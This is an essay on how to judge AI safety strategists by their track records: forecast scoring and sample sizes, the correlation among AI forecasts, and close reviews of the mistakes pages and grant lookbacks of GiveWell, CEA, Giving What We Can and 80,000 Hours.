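# Retrospective reviews, mistakes pages and forecasting track records in AI safety

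## What a track record has to contain

Several organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI publish lists of their errors, reviews of their old grants, reassessments of their old essays, and scores for their old predictions. These records matter most to people deciding whose advice to follow. An AI strategist (a person or organisation that advises on what to do about those risks) may recommend a pause in development, a new law, or more money for one kind of research. Events rarely test such advice soon enough to help the people who must act on it.

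The practice of publishing these accounts developed in a few connected institutions. Effective altruism is a movement, dating from around 2010, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of the funding and staff of AI safety has come from it. LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and AI, founded in 2009, where people first publicly developed many of the arguments about AI risk. GiveWell is an American charity evaluator, founded in 2007, that directs donations mainly to global health programmes. It does no AI work, but its practice of publishing these accounts is the oldest of the three and the best documented.

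Strategic questions in AI safety remain open despite long experience. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported AI safety work since 2015. Writing for the funder in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen still find "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about how quickly AI will progress and what different policies would do.

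The philosopher Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that experiments and formal proofs help to sort good work from bad in fields like physics and biology. In philosophy, futurism and the design of overall strategies for AI safety, people can only think about the work and argue over it. A claim about the year 2035 has a true answer, but nobody knows it when the claim has to be judged. Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating this kind of work "pretty weak", and points to how widespread and persistent the disagreements are.

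He also distinguishes two ways of evaluating something. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by checking its claims, or by looking at the professors' reputations and the peer review. Someone who can't check strategic advice directly has to rely on evidence about its source, and the adviser's past performance is an obvious example. A track record, in the strict sense, is a set of past judgments, chosen by a known rule, each compared with what happened.

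Organisations have tried to supply something like this in four ways:

- A mistakes page is a standing public page on which an organisation lists its own errors and what it did about them.
- In a retrospective review of grants, a funder goes back to money it gave out some years ago and asks what came of it.
- In a retrospective review of writing, authors or readers return to old texts and judge how well they have held up.
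- With graded predictions, someone compares dated forecasts with events and gives each a mark or a score.

None of these is automatically a track record. A mistakes page, for example, lists errors but not successes, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it. A page with thirty entries could come from a careless organisation or from a careful one that looks hard for its own mistakes.

### Five requirements

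A track record can guide trust only if it includes the original claim, recorded before the outcome was known. The record can be any dated text that the author can no longer edit. Memory is not a substitute, because people who know how things turned out tend to remember having expected it.

The claim then needs a resolution rule, which is a stated criterion for deciding whether the predicted event happened. "AI will become superhuman at mathematics" doesn't have one. "An AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025" comes much closer, though someone still has to decide whether a system counts if it worked on the problems outside the competition hall.

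The reader also needs a list of all the predictions or decisions that the record could have included, so that omissions show. Someone other than the author should judge the results. Self-grading, where the people who made the predictions also decide how they turned out, can go wrong even when those people are honest, because most predictions contain a vague word or two and an author knows which reading makes the prediction come out true.

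The last requirement is enough independent cases to tell skill from luck.

A remark by Berger and Oehlsen meets some of these requirements but not others. They write that some of the funder's earlier views on AI progress "now seem accurate or even conservative in retrospect". Their example is a 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that brings changes at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, would arrive by 2036. The estimate was public and dated, which is more than most institutions can offer. But the deadline is still ten years away, and the criterion leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The remark also covers only "some" early views without listing the others, and Berger and Oehlsen work for the organisation that made the estimate. Even in 2036, a single outcome won't show whether 10% was the right number. The remark may well be correct,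 but a sceptical reader can't use it to measure the funder's foresight.

### Scoring probabilities

When predictions carry probabilities, two measures do most of the work. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N predictions with probabilities p and outcomes o:

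Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, so they have no incentive to misstate them.

If a forecaster makes ten predictions at 80% and eight come true, each hit scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each miss scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The Brier score is the average of these ten values, (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

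She is perfectly calibrated on this set, but that alone is a modest achievement, since anyone who knew that about eight in ten such events happen could say 80% every time without knowing which eight would happen. A rival who gave 95% to the eight events that happened and 5% to the two that did not would score 0.0025. The score reflects how well each forecaster told the events apart, which calibration does not measure.

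The score also depends on how hard the questions were. A calibrated forecaster should expect a score of about 0.05 on questions that all warrant a forecast of 95%, but 0.16 on questions that all warrant 80%. So a Brier score means little unless it is compared with the scores of other people or a simple rule on the same questions. Simple rules can be hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests) answered 172 questions. On the 38 questions that had resolved by the time of the analysis, individual forecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change and another that extended the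 current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events, which did not occur, or quantities that change slowly.

Suppose the forecaster with ten predictions publishes only five of her eight hits. Her score on the published list is 0.04. Every entry is true, and a careful reader would see nothing odd, because a calibrated forecaster has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five predictions right at 80% confidence (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

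A much worse forecaster can do the same. Say he also made ten predictions at 80%, but only five came true. His full score is (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64)/10 = 0.34, so he would have done better to answer 50% every time. If he publishes only his five hits, his score is also 0.04. However carefully readers score the two published lists, they can't tell which forecaster was better without seeing all the predictions each one made.

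### How many predictions are enough

Even an honest and complete record can be too short. To keep the arithmetic simple, count each prediction as right or wrong, and ask whether a forecaster is right 70% of the time or only 60%. Suppose the reader wants a test that a true 60% forecaster passes by luck no more than one time in twenty, and that a true 70% forecaster passes four times in five (in statistical terms, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power). The usual approximation for the number of questions is

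n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142

or about 140 independent questions. That figure is for one forecaster against a fixed bar of 60%. Comparing two forecasters on separate sets of questions takes about 280 each, because luck now affects both sides. If both answer the same questions and tend to stumble on the same ones, the number falls.

Scoring the probabilities uses more of the information, but it still takes many questions to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post written for the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulates contests between a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and rivals whose probabilities contain random error. With 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50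 questions, the worst rival still beat the perfect forecaster in about 8% of contests, and a rival with half as much error won about 24%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post objected that the simulated gaps are small by real standards, because score differences among the top 20 in a recent Metaculus contest were about as large as the largest gap in the simulation. If so, real contests can separate people with somewhat fewer questions than the simulation suggests. But both the post and the commenter assume that the questions are independent, and predictions about AI are far from independent.

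*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for outcomes that are as uncorrelated as possible, so that no forecaster gains too much from one lucky guess that proves right on many questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, treats its questions as independent, and its statistical appendix acknowledges that this may overstate confidence if accuracy is correlated within a topic. By a standard formula, if the results on every pair of questions have correlation r, then n questions carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at only 0.1, 140 questions are worth about nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above ten.

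Four questions in the 2022 tournament, for example, were about AI benchmarks: three tests of language models, and gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about one in 32,000. It is far more plausible that the superforecasters made one mistake, about the general pace of AI, which was counted four times in the scoring. Domain experts did better on all four questions, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, against the superforecasters' 9.7%, but by the same reasoning that is closer to one success than to four.

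Data on the AI systems themselves also support this, though less directly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation is nearly as high between categories such as maths and coding as within them. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that one component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores across twelve benchmarks, and that the leading factor closely tracks a model's release date. These correlations are between models' scores, and a forecaster's errors could in principle behave differently. But if newer models improve on nearly everything at once, someone who guesses the overall pace correctly will be right about many benchmarks together, so a long list of correct AI predictions may rest on one good guess.

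A forecaster could avoid this by answering questions on many unrelated subjects, but the score would then be weaker evidence of their skill at forecasting AI. The same tournament participants who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

### Competence, accuracy and judgment

A record can meet all five requirements and still cover a different ability from the one readers want to assess. It may show operational competence, which is the ability to run an organisation well by keeping accurate accounts, checking facts before publication, treating applicants properly and repairing errors. It may show forecasting accuracy, which is the ability to put good probabilities on events. Readers usually want to assess strategic judgment, the ability to choose actions that leave the world better off than the alternatives would have,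 and this is the hardest of the three to observe.

Operational competence is weak evidence about the rest of a track record. An organisation can balance its accounts and publish reports with no false figures while running a programme that makes things worse, and a disorganised group may be right about what matters. Gross incompetence is still some reason for doubt, because an organisation that can't find errors in its own spreadsheets may also miss them in its arguments.

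Forecasting accuracy has a stronger claim to inclusion, because most strategies rest on predictions. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2060 will prepare differently from someone who expects it in 2028. But two strategists can agree on every prediction and still disagree about what to do. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) gives the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching the goal would be good or bad. Two people could both give a law a 70% chance of passing, and so earn identical Brier scores, while holding opposite views on whether anyone should support it.

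To test whether near-term accuracy is related to longer-range views, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none were significant. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because accuracy scores from 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Even a strong correlation would have shown only which way the accurate forecasters lean, since nobody yet knows which estimates for 2100 are right. Still, for now the result rules out simply adopting whatever the best near-term forecasters believe about the century. Questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a better test.

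For strategic judgment there is often nothing to score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) counts steering a body of research, and dividing resources between its directions, among the tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, an essay from inside a funder of such work, admits to lacking the "strategic clarity and forecasting ability" to know which intermediate goals are even net-positive. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight.)

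The small early steps of a big plan can show whether the plan is feasible. Years before any new pandemic arrives, a project to detect new pandemics early can test whether its software finds known viruses in sequencing data. A strategist who never reports on such steps deserves less trust than one who does. But the steps don't show whether the plan's goal was worth pursuing. A funder whose grantee helped to pass a law can confirm that the law passed, and perhaps that the grantee's work made a difference. To learn whether the grant was wise, the funder would also have to know what would have happened without the law, and whether that would have been worse.

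## GiveWell's mistakes page and grant reviews

GiveWell can find out whether it was right much more easily than an AI strategist can. It funds mosquito nets, vaccinations and vitamin A capsules, which it can count and price, and randomised trials have measured the effects of such programmes. If GiveWell has trouble learning something about its own decisions, funders of AI safety work will probably have more trouble learning the same about theirs.

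### How the page began

The current version of the page (GiveWell, 2025) describes two mistakes from 2007, GiveWell's first year of research. In June, GiveWell had sorted charities into causes, such as saving lives and global poverty, and committed to one grant per cause. Its board had high confidence in two of the life-saving applicants and very low confidence in every applicant on global poverty. The top applicant in each cause still got a grant of the same size, and the second strong life-saving charity got nothing.

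The other mistake hurt GiveWell more. In December 2007 its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, tried to get publicity for GiveWell by commenting on many blogs under their first names without saying they worked there. In a smaller number of comments and emails, they deliberately hid who they were. GiveWell then published a disclosure and an apology, informed all its donors, and held a board meeting. The board imposed penalties, published them with an audio recording of the meeting, and increased its oversight of the staff. Many people who had never heard of GiveWell became extremely hostile to it. The episode was also obviously embarrassing for an organisation that asks charities to discuss their failures in public.

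GiveWell's account of the episode has become harsher over the years. In the 2015 version of the page, GiveWell cited as a mitigating factor that the two men had used their real first names. By March 2019, it had changed this to say that they had not given their full names or affiliation (GiveWell, 2019).

### Which mistakes qualify

In the introduction to the November 2025 version, GiveWell says it has tried to include preventable mistakes that may have affected its decisions and that taught it lessons leading to meaningful changes. It has tried especially hard to include anything that might make donors reconsider giving. It leaves out missteps "where the main cost was to our productivity or growth", and it doesn't list every small research error it corrects. Readers can suggest additions.

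To qualify for the page, a mistake must have led to a meaningful change, so almost every entry should come with a remedy, and they all do. The rule excludes mistakes that GiveWell recognised but learned nothing from, so the remedies are poor evidence of how many of its mistakes GiveWell fixes.

The written rule also seems to be newer than most of the page. In December 2024, the page's introduction contained only links to GiveWell's progress reviews and a request for other items to list (GiveWell 2024).

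### What the 43 entries are about

The November 2025 version has 11 major and 32 smaller entries. Sorted by main subject, they fall out roughly like this:

| Main subject | Major | Smaller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication, publishing and disclosure | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Running the organisation (staff, planning, money, systems) | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Research methods and conclusions | 0 | 8 | 8 |
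| Grant decisions | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Some entries fit in two rows. For example, the failure to hire an economist between 2014 and 2016 is counted here under running the organisation, but it also slowed the research. Errors of research or grantmaking would not make up most of the page under any reasonable sorting, and none of the major entries is about a wrong research conclusion.

One of the smaller entries is an oversight about people who would have got nets, vaccines or vitamin A from other sources. GiveWell thought this oversight could have lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of net distribution in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 15–30%. One of the major entries is that GiveWell used some donors' email addresses in 2020 to look for potential new donors through Facebook. It uploaded the addresses in scrambled form without first giving those donors a chance to opt out, and deleted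 the resulting target audience 18 days later. This ranking makes more sense if "major" means likely to upset donors than if it means likely to misdirect money.

Most of the entries are also old. Of the 43 problems, 28 were over by the end of 2014. Only two began after 2020: a miscalculation of how much money GiveWell would carry over from 2021, and a 2022 scam in which someone tricked it into refunding a cryptocurrency donation, which cost it $4,600. Another six began earlier and continued past 2020. GiveWell may make fewer mistakes now, but it is also slow to list them, so more entries for recent years may still come. For example, in late 2021 it believed it would raise $1 billion a year by 2025, and it didn't post this "massive overestimate" until April 2024.

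GiveWell often doesn't say who noticed an error. When it does, the person was usually an employee. In 2012, a staff member's audit found that GiveWell had published two sets of conversation notes before the other party approved them, and another employee noticed that a report on cash transfers misstated GiveWell's view. Outsiders found at least four of the problems. An Australian donor pointed out that GiveWell had wrongly told individuals they could deduct gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation from their taxes. The charity Deworm the World reported a spreadsheet error that had raised its own recommended grant by $100,000.

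Very few of the mistakes changed what GiveWell recommended. No entry describes a charity losing its top rating because of an error, although GiveWell thinks not having an economist may have led it to recommend fewer top charities. In 2014 it advised Good Ventures, a large foundation, before finishing its analysis. It would later have suggested more money for the Against Malaria Foundation and less for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, so it adjusted its advice to other donors to compensate. The clearest case of misallocated money is the one from June 2007.

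### What GiveWell removed

The 2015 version of the page had 44 entries, 12 of them major. By March 2019 GiveWell had dropped 17, moved one from major to smaller, and added seven, which left 34. It has dropped none since then. The 2025 version has nine more entries, one of which came from splitting an older entry in two.

Many of the dropped entries were trivial, such as website outages and a broken sign-up form, but some were the page's best evidence about strategy. In the 2015 version, GiveWell recalled that in 2008 it had planned around marketing when it should have concentrated on research. In 2010 it spent a lot of time on a report about equality of opportunity in the United States, a cause it did not think especially promising. In early 2011 it spent about three months on roughly ten charities, most of which it already thought unlikely to earn its highest ratings. After changing its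 method in June, it was able to consider close to 100 charities that year.

These were mistakes about what to work on, and they mainly hurt productivity and growth, so the present rule excludes them. In 2015 GiveWell described the page as covering "strategies we should have planned and executed differently" as well as mistakes. Poor call quality on Skype, which may have made GiveWell look unprofessional to people on the calls, has stayed on the list. The rule suits a donor who wants to know whether GiveWell is honest and careful, but it excludes much of what someone assessing its strategic judgment would want to know.

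GiveWell's current mistakes page links to four earlier versions, which makes it much easier for readers to see what GiveWell has removed.

### The research GiveWell did not publish

The longest-running entry concerns research that GiveWell did but never published. In 2016 it began reviewing the evidence on many health and poverty programmes to decide which deserved closer study. GiveWell wrote in the March 2019 version of the page that it had published only about ten interim reports from this work by the end of 2018. It attributed this to its failure to build up publishing staff, and planned to hire more people.

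In the current version, the note marked "posted December 2018" includes a plan to make progress in 2020 and no longer mentions a larger team. GiveWell apparently rewrote the note and kept the old date. The change is minor, but a reader without the archived copy would judge GiveWell against the wrong plan, so a track record needs text that the author can no longer edit.

In 2020 GiveWell moved its unpublished charity reviews into a separate entry and closed it, having decided not to publish the reviews because they were out of date. In September 2023 it acknowledged that it had posted no update in 2020 and said it now expected to publish a page on every grant it recommends. Pages on grants to top charities usually appeared within three months.

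In another update in November 2025, GiveWell said it had published 50 grant pages in eight months, more than in all of 2024, but remained "significantly short" of its target. Twenty-two grant pages were still unpublished after three months, and eight of those grants were more than six months old. Researchers must now have a draft of the page ready when they request approval for a grant.

GiveWell deserves credit for keeping an unresolved failure at the top of the list and attaching an unflattering number to it. But the number measures something other than the original failure, which was about reviews of programmes. Most of the later figures are about grant pages. GiveWell has never said how many of the reviews it began in 2016 are still private, so after nine years a reader can't tell how much of the original backlog is left.

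### The first lookbacks

In July 2025 GiveWell announced its first two "lookbacks", which are reviews of single grants, usually two to three years after GiveWell made them. In a comment on the announcement, *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), a reader asked how lookbacks differed from the reviews GiveWell had published since 2011. Chandler Brotak replied for GiveWell that it had reviewed charities' performance and assessed major failures but had never formally evaluated its past grants. GiveWell had been recommending charities for 18 years by then. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), a speaker conceded that it had not always done such assessments as well as it ideally would have.

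One of the two grants went to New Incentives, which pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring infants to be vaccinated. For the lookback, in its corrected version, GiveWell (2025) set its estimates from 2020 beside new ones:

| | Estimate in 2020 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | $16.8 million | $16.8 million |
| Cost per child enrolled | $38 | $18 |
| Children enrolled | about 440,000 | about 910,000 |
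| Share who would have been vaccinated anyway | 67% | 76% |
| Risk that an unvaccinated child dies of a vaccine-preventable disease before age five | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Effectiveness of the vaccines | 57% | 55% |
| Deaths averted before age five, unadjusted | 3,676 | 6,452 |
| Total deaths averted, adjusted | 4,297 | 7,937 |

In the 2020 column, about 33% of 440,000 children would be vaccinated only because of the programme. Multiplying that number of children by the 4.4% risk and the 57% effectiveness gives roughly 3,640 deaths averted, which matches GiveWell's figure apart from rounding. GiveWell then added 40% for deaths averted later in life and made smaller adjustments for factors such as doubts about the charity's data and what other funders might have done.

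Most of the improvement came from the lower cost per child, which roughly doubled the estimate. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, the charity's efforts and the fall of the Nigerian currency, but has not investigated the causes in depth.

Costs and enrolments come from the charity's records and are the closest the lookback has to observed results. GiveWell had not yet fully reviewed the surveys that would show how far vaccination rates rose as the programme grew, so it still relied on a trial from 2017–2020. The risk of death is modelled, and it rose partly because GiveWell now assumes that vaccines avert 0.75 deaths from other causes for each death they avert directly, up from 0.5. GiveWell is highly uncertain about that number. The figure of 7,937 lives saved is an estimate, not a count. The lookback compares an old GiveWell estimate with a newer one, and only some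 of the inputs to the newer one are measurements.

The second lookback covers a 2021 grant of $7.5 million to Helen Keller Intl, which supports government campaigns that give young children vitamin A. GiveWell now estimates that the money spent in the first two years will avert about 450 deaths, compared with 2,200 under its original assumptions.

Almost none of this drop came from poor delivery. GiveWell had expected the programme to deliver about 11 million supplements in those two years and believes it did, though it has concerns about the surveys behind that figure. The larger errors were in GiveWell's own assumptions. It had estimated vitamin A deficiency in Nigeria at 25%, then lowered that to about 14% after a newer survey. It had also guessed that 5% of children would get supplements without the programme, a figure it used everywhere the charity worked. Its estimate for these states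 is now about 45%. Given what it knows now, GiveWell would have funded only two of the five states.

A review that asked only whether the charity had done what it promised would have called this grant a success.

### Twelve days later

GiveWell announced the lookbacks on July 9, 2025, and on July 21 it found an error in the one on New Incentives. The headline estimate in the first version of GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) was that $120 million in grants had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths, compared with 17,000 under the original cost assumptions. GiveWell explains in the correction that it had used the costs it predicted when making the grants instead of what the charity actually spent. The correct figure was about 45,000 deaths.

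It also called its original framing misleading. About $80 million of the $120 million had not been spent by the end of 2023, so most of this "look back" was a forecast. The corrected version therefore concentrates on the first grant.

How the error was found is a good argument for publishing calculations. GiveWell credits an outside critique, though it was unrelated to the actual mistake. The critique was almost certainly made in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, because GiveWell's description of its re-analysis uses the same calculation. A reader named Nick had roughly calculated a ceiling on the number of deaths averted, and it was well below GiveWell's estimate. Vicky, a research associate at GiveWell, replied that he had used the 1.5 million children enrolled in a single year, when the grants would cover about 6.3 million over several years. Nick accepted this. But GiveWell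 kept checking, and noticed that the charity had announced its five-millionth infant when GiveWell's own model had about six million through 2026. Investigating that mismatch led GiveWell to the real errors.

Nick thought the estimate was too high when it was too low, but his question exposed a mistake that GiveWell's own review had missed. New Incentives staff had also read the lookback before publication. GiveWell kept the faulty version online and posted corrected lookbacks on October 7.

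The November 2025 version of the mistakes page does not list the error. GiveWell's rule may not require listing it, since the correction did not change the conclusion that the grant had beaten expectations. But someone who read only that page would not learn that GiveWell had to correct its first two lookbacks.

GiveWell also decides which grants to review. It chose the first two because enough time had passed, the findings could inform upcoming decisions, and the grants were large or otherwise important. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) still describes evaluating only a subset of completed grants. The reasons for choosing the first two are sensible, but readers can't use grants selected this way to estimate how often GiveWell's grants do better or worse than expected.

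### GiveWell's predictions about its grants

The New Incentives lookback also includes 21 dated predictions, each with a probability. GiveWell judged eight of them accurate, or about 40%. Grading probabilities this way is crude, because it treats each forecast as either right or wrong, and it can be too harsh. For example, GiveWell had forecast a 25% chance of a grant of at least $35.5 million by May 2023. It made a grant of $12.6 million and marked the forecast as a failure.

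GiveWell did not report a Brier score, but the one calculated from the table is about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. If its stated probabilities had been well calibrated, the expected score would have been about 0.20. Its misses included an 85% chance of funding extra payments to caregivers by March 2024, a decision that slipped to April. It also gave a 25% chance to frequent vaccine shortages in late 2022, and shortages were several times worse than the threshold.

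The score is bad, but it is weaker evidence than a score from 21 independent predictions would be. Four pairs of questions each cover a single quantity at two thresholds, three other questions cover shortages in successive periods, and one question appears twice. The repeated question was whether the rotavirus vaccine would be widely available by the end of 2022. GiveWell put the probability at 65% in January and lowered it to 40% in May, but the original forecast would have scored better.

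The choice of questions is also odd, because six of the 21 are about GiveWell's own later decisions or estimates and none is about deaths averted or the programme's effect on vaccination rates. GiveWell admits that it made no explicit predictions about enrolment or the speed of expansion. It had written down the most important number, an expected cost per child, in 2020, but had not attached a probability to it.

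Some pressure for this kind of grading came from outside GiveWell. In 2023, Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity and also assesses charity evaluators, named forecast reviews as an area for improvement. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* reports progress there, but the group still wants GiveWell to justify its subjective inputs better.

### Red teaming the top charities

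In 2023 GiveWell "red teamed" its four top charities without waiting for results. It looked for weaknesses in its own case for them, with some help from outside experts, and found four problems that it called mistakes and ten others that needed more work. GiveWell predicted that fixing them would lead to $5–40 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and would prevent another $5–40 million.

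GiveWell's December 2025 follow-up, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, puts the actual effect at about $37 million in new grants and $20 million in grants prevented, out of roughly $340 million. Both amounts are within the predicted ranges, though the ranges were wide and GiveWell estimated the results itself. GiveWell also subjectively rated its progress on each of the 14 problems, with scores ranging from 4 to 8 out of ten.

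Most of the effect came from GiveWell comparing several sources for figures on deaths and disease instead of relying on one. It found that its original source had badly underestimated malaria in Chad, and directed more than $29 million there. It also decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in Anambra, Nigeria, where the original source had overestimated malaria.

Other problems turned out to matter less. GiveWell had assumed that 5–10% of people would have nets without its campaigns, and now estimates 25–30% for children under five. This lowered its estimate of the nets' cost-effectiveness by 20–25% but did not change any grants.

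One admission on GiveWell's mistakes page seems to have been wrong. GiveWell worries there that it underestimated how fast vaccination was rising in Nigeria without New Incentives, which would make the programme look better than it is. When GiveWell examined survey data from 2013 to 2023, it concluded that the unvaccinated group had been shrinking by about 2% a year, not the 5% it had assumed. That made the programme look 8–20% *more* cost-effective. The October 2025 update on the mistakes page mentions a revision but not its direction. Readers may be less inclined to check an admission of error than a claim of success.

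### Where results cannot be measured

An AI safety funder could start a mistakes page like GiveWell's immediately, because almost nothing on that page depends on knowing a grant's results. For the same reason, the new page would mostly provide evidence about the funder's honesty and administrative competence.

Lookbacks would lose much more of their value in AI safety. GiveWell's review of New Incentives rests on a randomised trial, mortality data and a count of children. The funder of a research group or a policy campaign could check what the grantee spent and produced, but that wouldn't show how much good the grant did. The Helen Keller grant met its delivery target while its estimated benefit fell by four-fifths, which GiveWell discovered through a survey of vitamin A deficiency in Nigeria. No survey can establish how much a paper on AI alignment reduced the risk of catastrophe. A funder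 could still usefully write down its assumptions and return to them three years later, but any difference might show only that its opinions had changed.

Probabilistic predictions should transfer well to the parts of a plan that resolve soon, such as whether a grantee will hire a team or a bill will reach a vote. GiveWell's table suggests that even an experienced funder can predict such outcomes badly, so a newer funder has reason to start scoring its predictions.

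GiveWell attributes $37 million in new grants to its red teaming, and about $34 million of that came from comparing its disease figures with other datasets. AI strategists can't make a similar check because they have no second dataset on the probability of catastrophe. They can still use red teaming to look for neglected alternatives and weak assumptions in the reasoning behind a decision, which doesn't require measurable results.

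## Mistakes pages at effective altruism and AI safety organisations

Three effective altruism organisations close to AI safety have kept mistakes pages like GiveWell's: the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum; Giving What We Can, which runs a giving pledge; and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. 80,000 Hours is the most relevant here because it has encouraged people to work on AI safety for years.

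The three organisations were linked, so they did not take up the practice independently. CEA began as a small umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. It merged Giving What We Can into its own work in 2016, and by the end of 2020 had let it operate independently again. 80,000 Hours called CEA its parent organisation in 2017, and did not leave Effective Ventures, the legal entity that had also housed CEA, until April 1, 2025.

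The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* and the equivalent page at Giving What We Can have nearly identical introductions. Both organisations want to acknowledge how their mistakes affected others, explain problems that readers may have noticed, and help readers decide whether the fixes are adequate. Both say the list is incomplete and advise readers to look at what the organisation has produced "rather than just taking our word for things". The pages also share some entries, including one about a pledge form that was broken for two weeks in 2017.

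| | CEA | Giving What We Can | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Mostly mistakes that affected outsiders | Mostly mistakes that affected outsiders | A selection of lessons from its own reviews |
| What stays out | Most mistakes that affected only staff; many ways in which projects were inefficient | Many ways in which projects were inefficient | No stated exclusions |
| Last update | January 2024 | April 2023 | Early 2023 |
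| Notice that the page is not maintained | Yes (September 2026) | No (November 2026) | Yes (August 2026) |
| Typical entries | Missed commitments, slow replies, unbalanced content | Outdated content, unclear criteria, too few staff | Hiring, planning, misleading advice |

CEA and Giving What We Can don't try to list every way in which their projects were "inefficient or suboptimal", so their mistakes pages, like GiveWell's, leave out many strategic mistakes.

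### What CEA admits

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has roughly thirty entries on its mistakes page, and many are about broken promises. It announced an online platform for local groups in 2017 and never launched it. During 2018 it named several dates for opening a grant round and missed them. In 2021 nobody checked the inbox for conference applicants for 36 days.

CEA staff sent messages that CEA now considers dishonest to fill a conference in 2016, using fake deadlines and emails sent in the names of people who had not vetted them. CEA also says that it presented EA Funds, its service for pooling donations, too favourably, partly by retroactively lowering the standard for success.

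Several entries are about reviews that CEA never published. It repeatedly promised a public assessment of EA Grants, which ran from 2017 to 2020, but did not produce one. It now thinks such assessments would very likely have made the programme more effective. It also promised a detailed review of a 2016 fellowship, but has since decided that too much time has passed for one to be worthwhile.

CEA is much less specific about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known supporters, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. 80,000 Hours had held him up as an example to readers, which it calls a mistake it deeply regrets. It removed most references to him, kept the original story and podcast page with notes about the collapse, and changed how it vets such stories. CEA also has a section on FTX, but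 names no mistake of its own in it. The section reports that a law firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. That finding is important, but a reader assessing CEA's judgment would also want to know whether CEA should have been warier of Bankman-Fried.

In September 2022 an anonymous writer published *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, a long review based mostly on public information. The review concluded that CEA's mistakes page generally understated the number, severity and duration of the mistakes, and advised CEA to fix the page or remove it. CEA staff had seen drafts. Shortly before or after publication, CEA updated the page to cover several of the criticisms, and the writer had to link to an old copy to show readers what had been missing.

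One of the writer's examples was that CEA originally described running too many projects as a problem only through 2016. CEA now gives the dates as 2016 to 2020. It deserves credit for making changes and linking to the review, but anyone who relied on the older text would have thought the problem ended four years earlier than it did.

### A $96 million reporting error

Giving What We Can's largest error in dollar terms was in its donation records. Members report their own gifts, and one very large recurring donation was recorded incorrectly from 2014 to 2023, leaving the records off by $96 million. Giving What We Can doesn't explicitly say whether the records were too high or too low, but they were almost certainly too high, because it removed the recurring donation and corrected the past ones.

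The error made the total on Giving What We Can's front page wrong, but the organisation says it never used the donation in its impact evaluations. It has since published a summary of other possible errors in its databases and set up an alert for very large reported donations.

This is a good entry for an operational mistake. It gives the size, dates, effect and remedy, and a reader can see how the remedy would catch a similar error. It omits the front-page total before and after, so a reader can't tell from the entry what share of the total was wrong.

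Giving What We Can found the error while working on its 2023 impact evaluation. In a separate entry, it admits that after its 2016 evaluation, it should have produced another in 2021 or 2022. An evaluation then would probably have caught the error a year or two earlier.

None of this is much evidence about whether Giving What We Can recommends good charities. Another entry is more relevant, because the organisation had said on its front page that it "found four high-impact cause areas", which implied that it had done research it had not.

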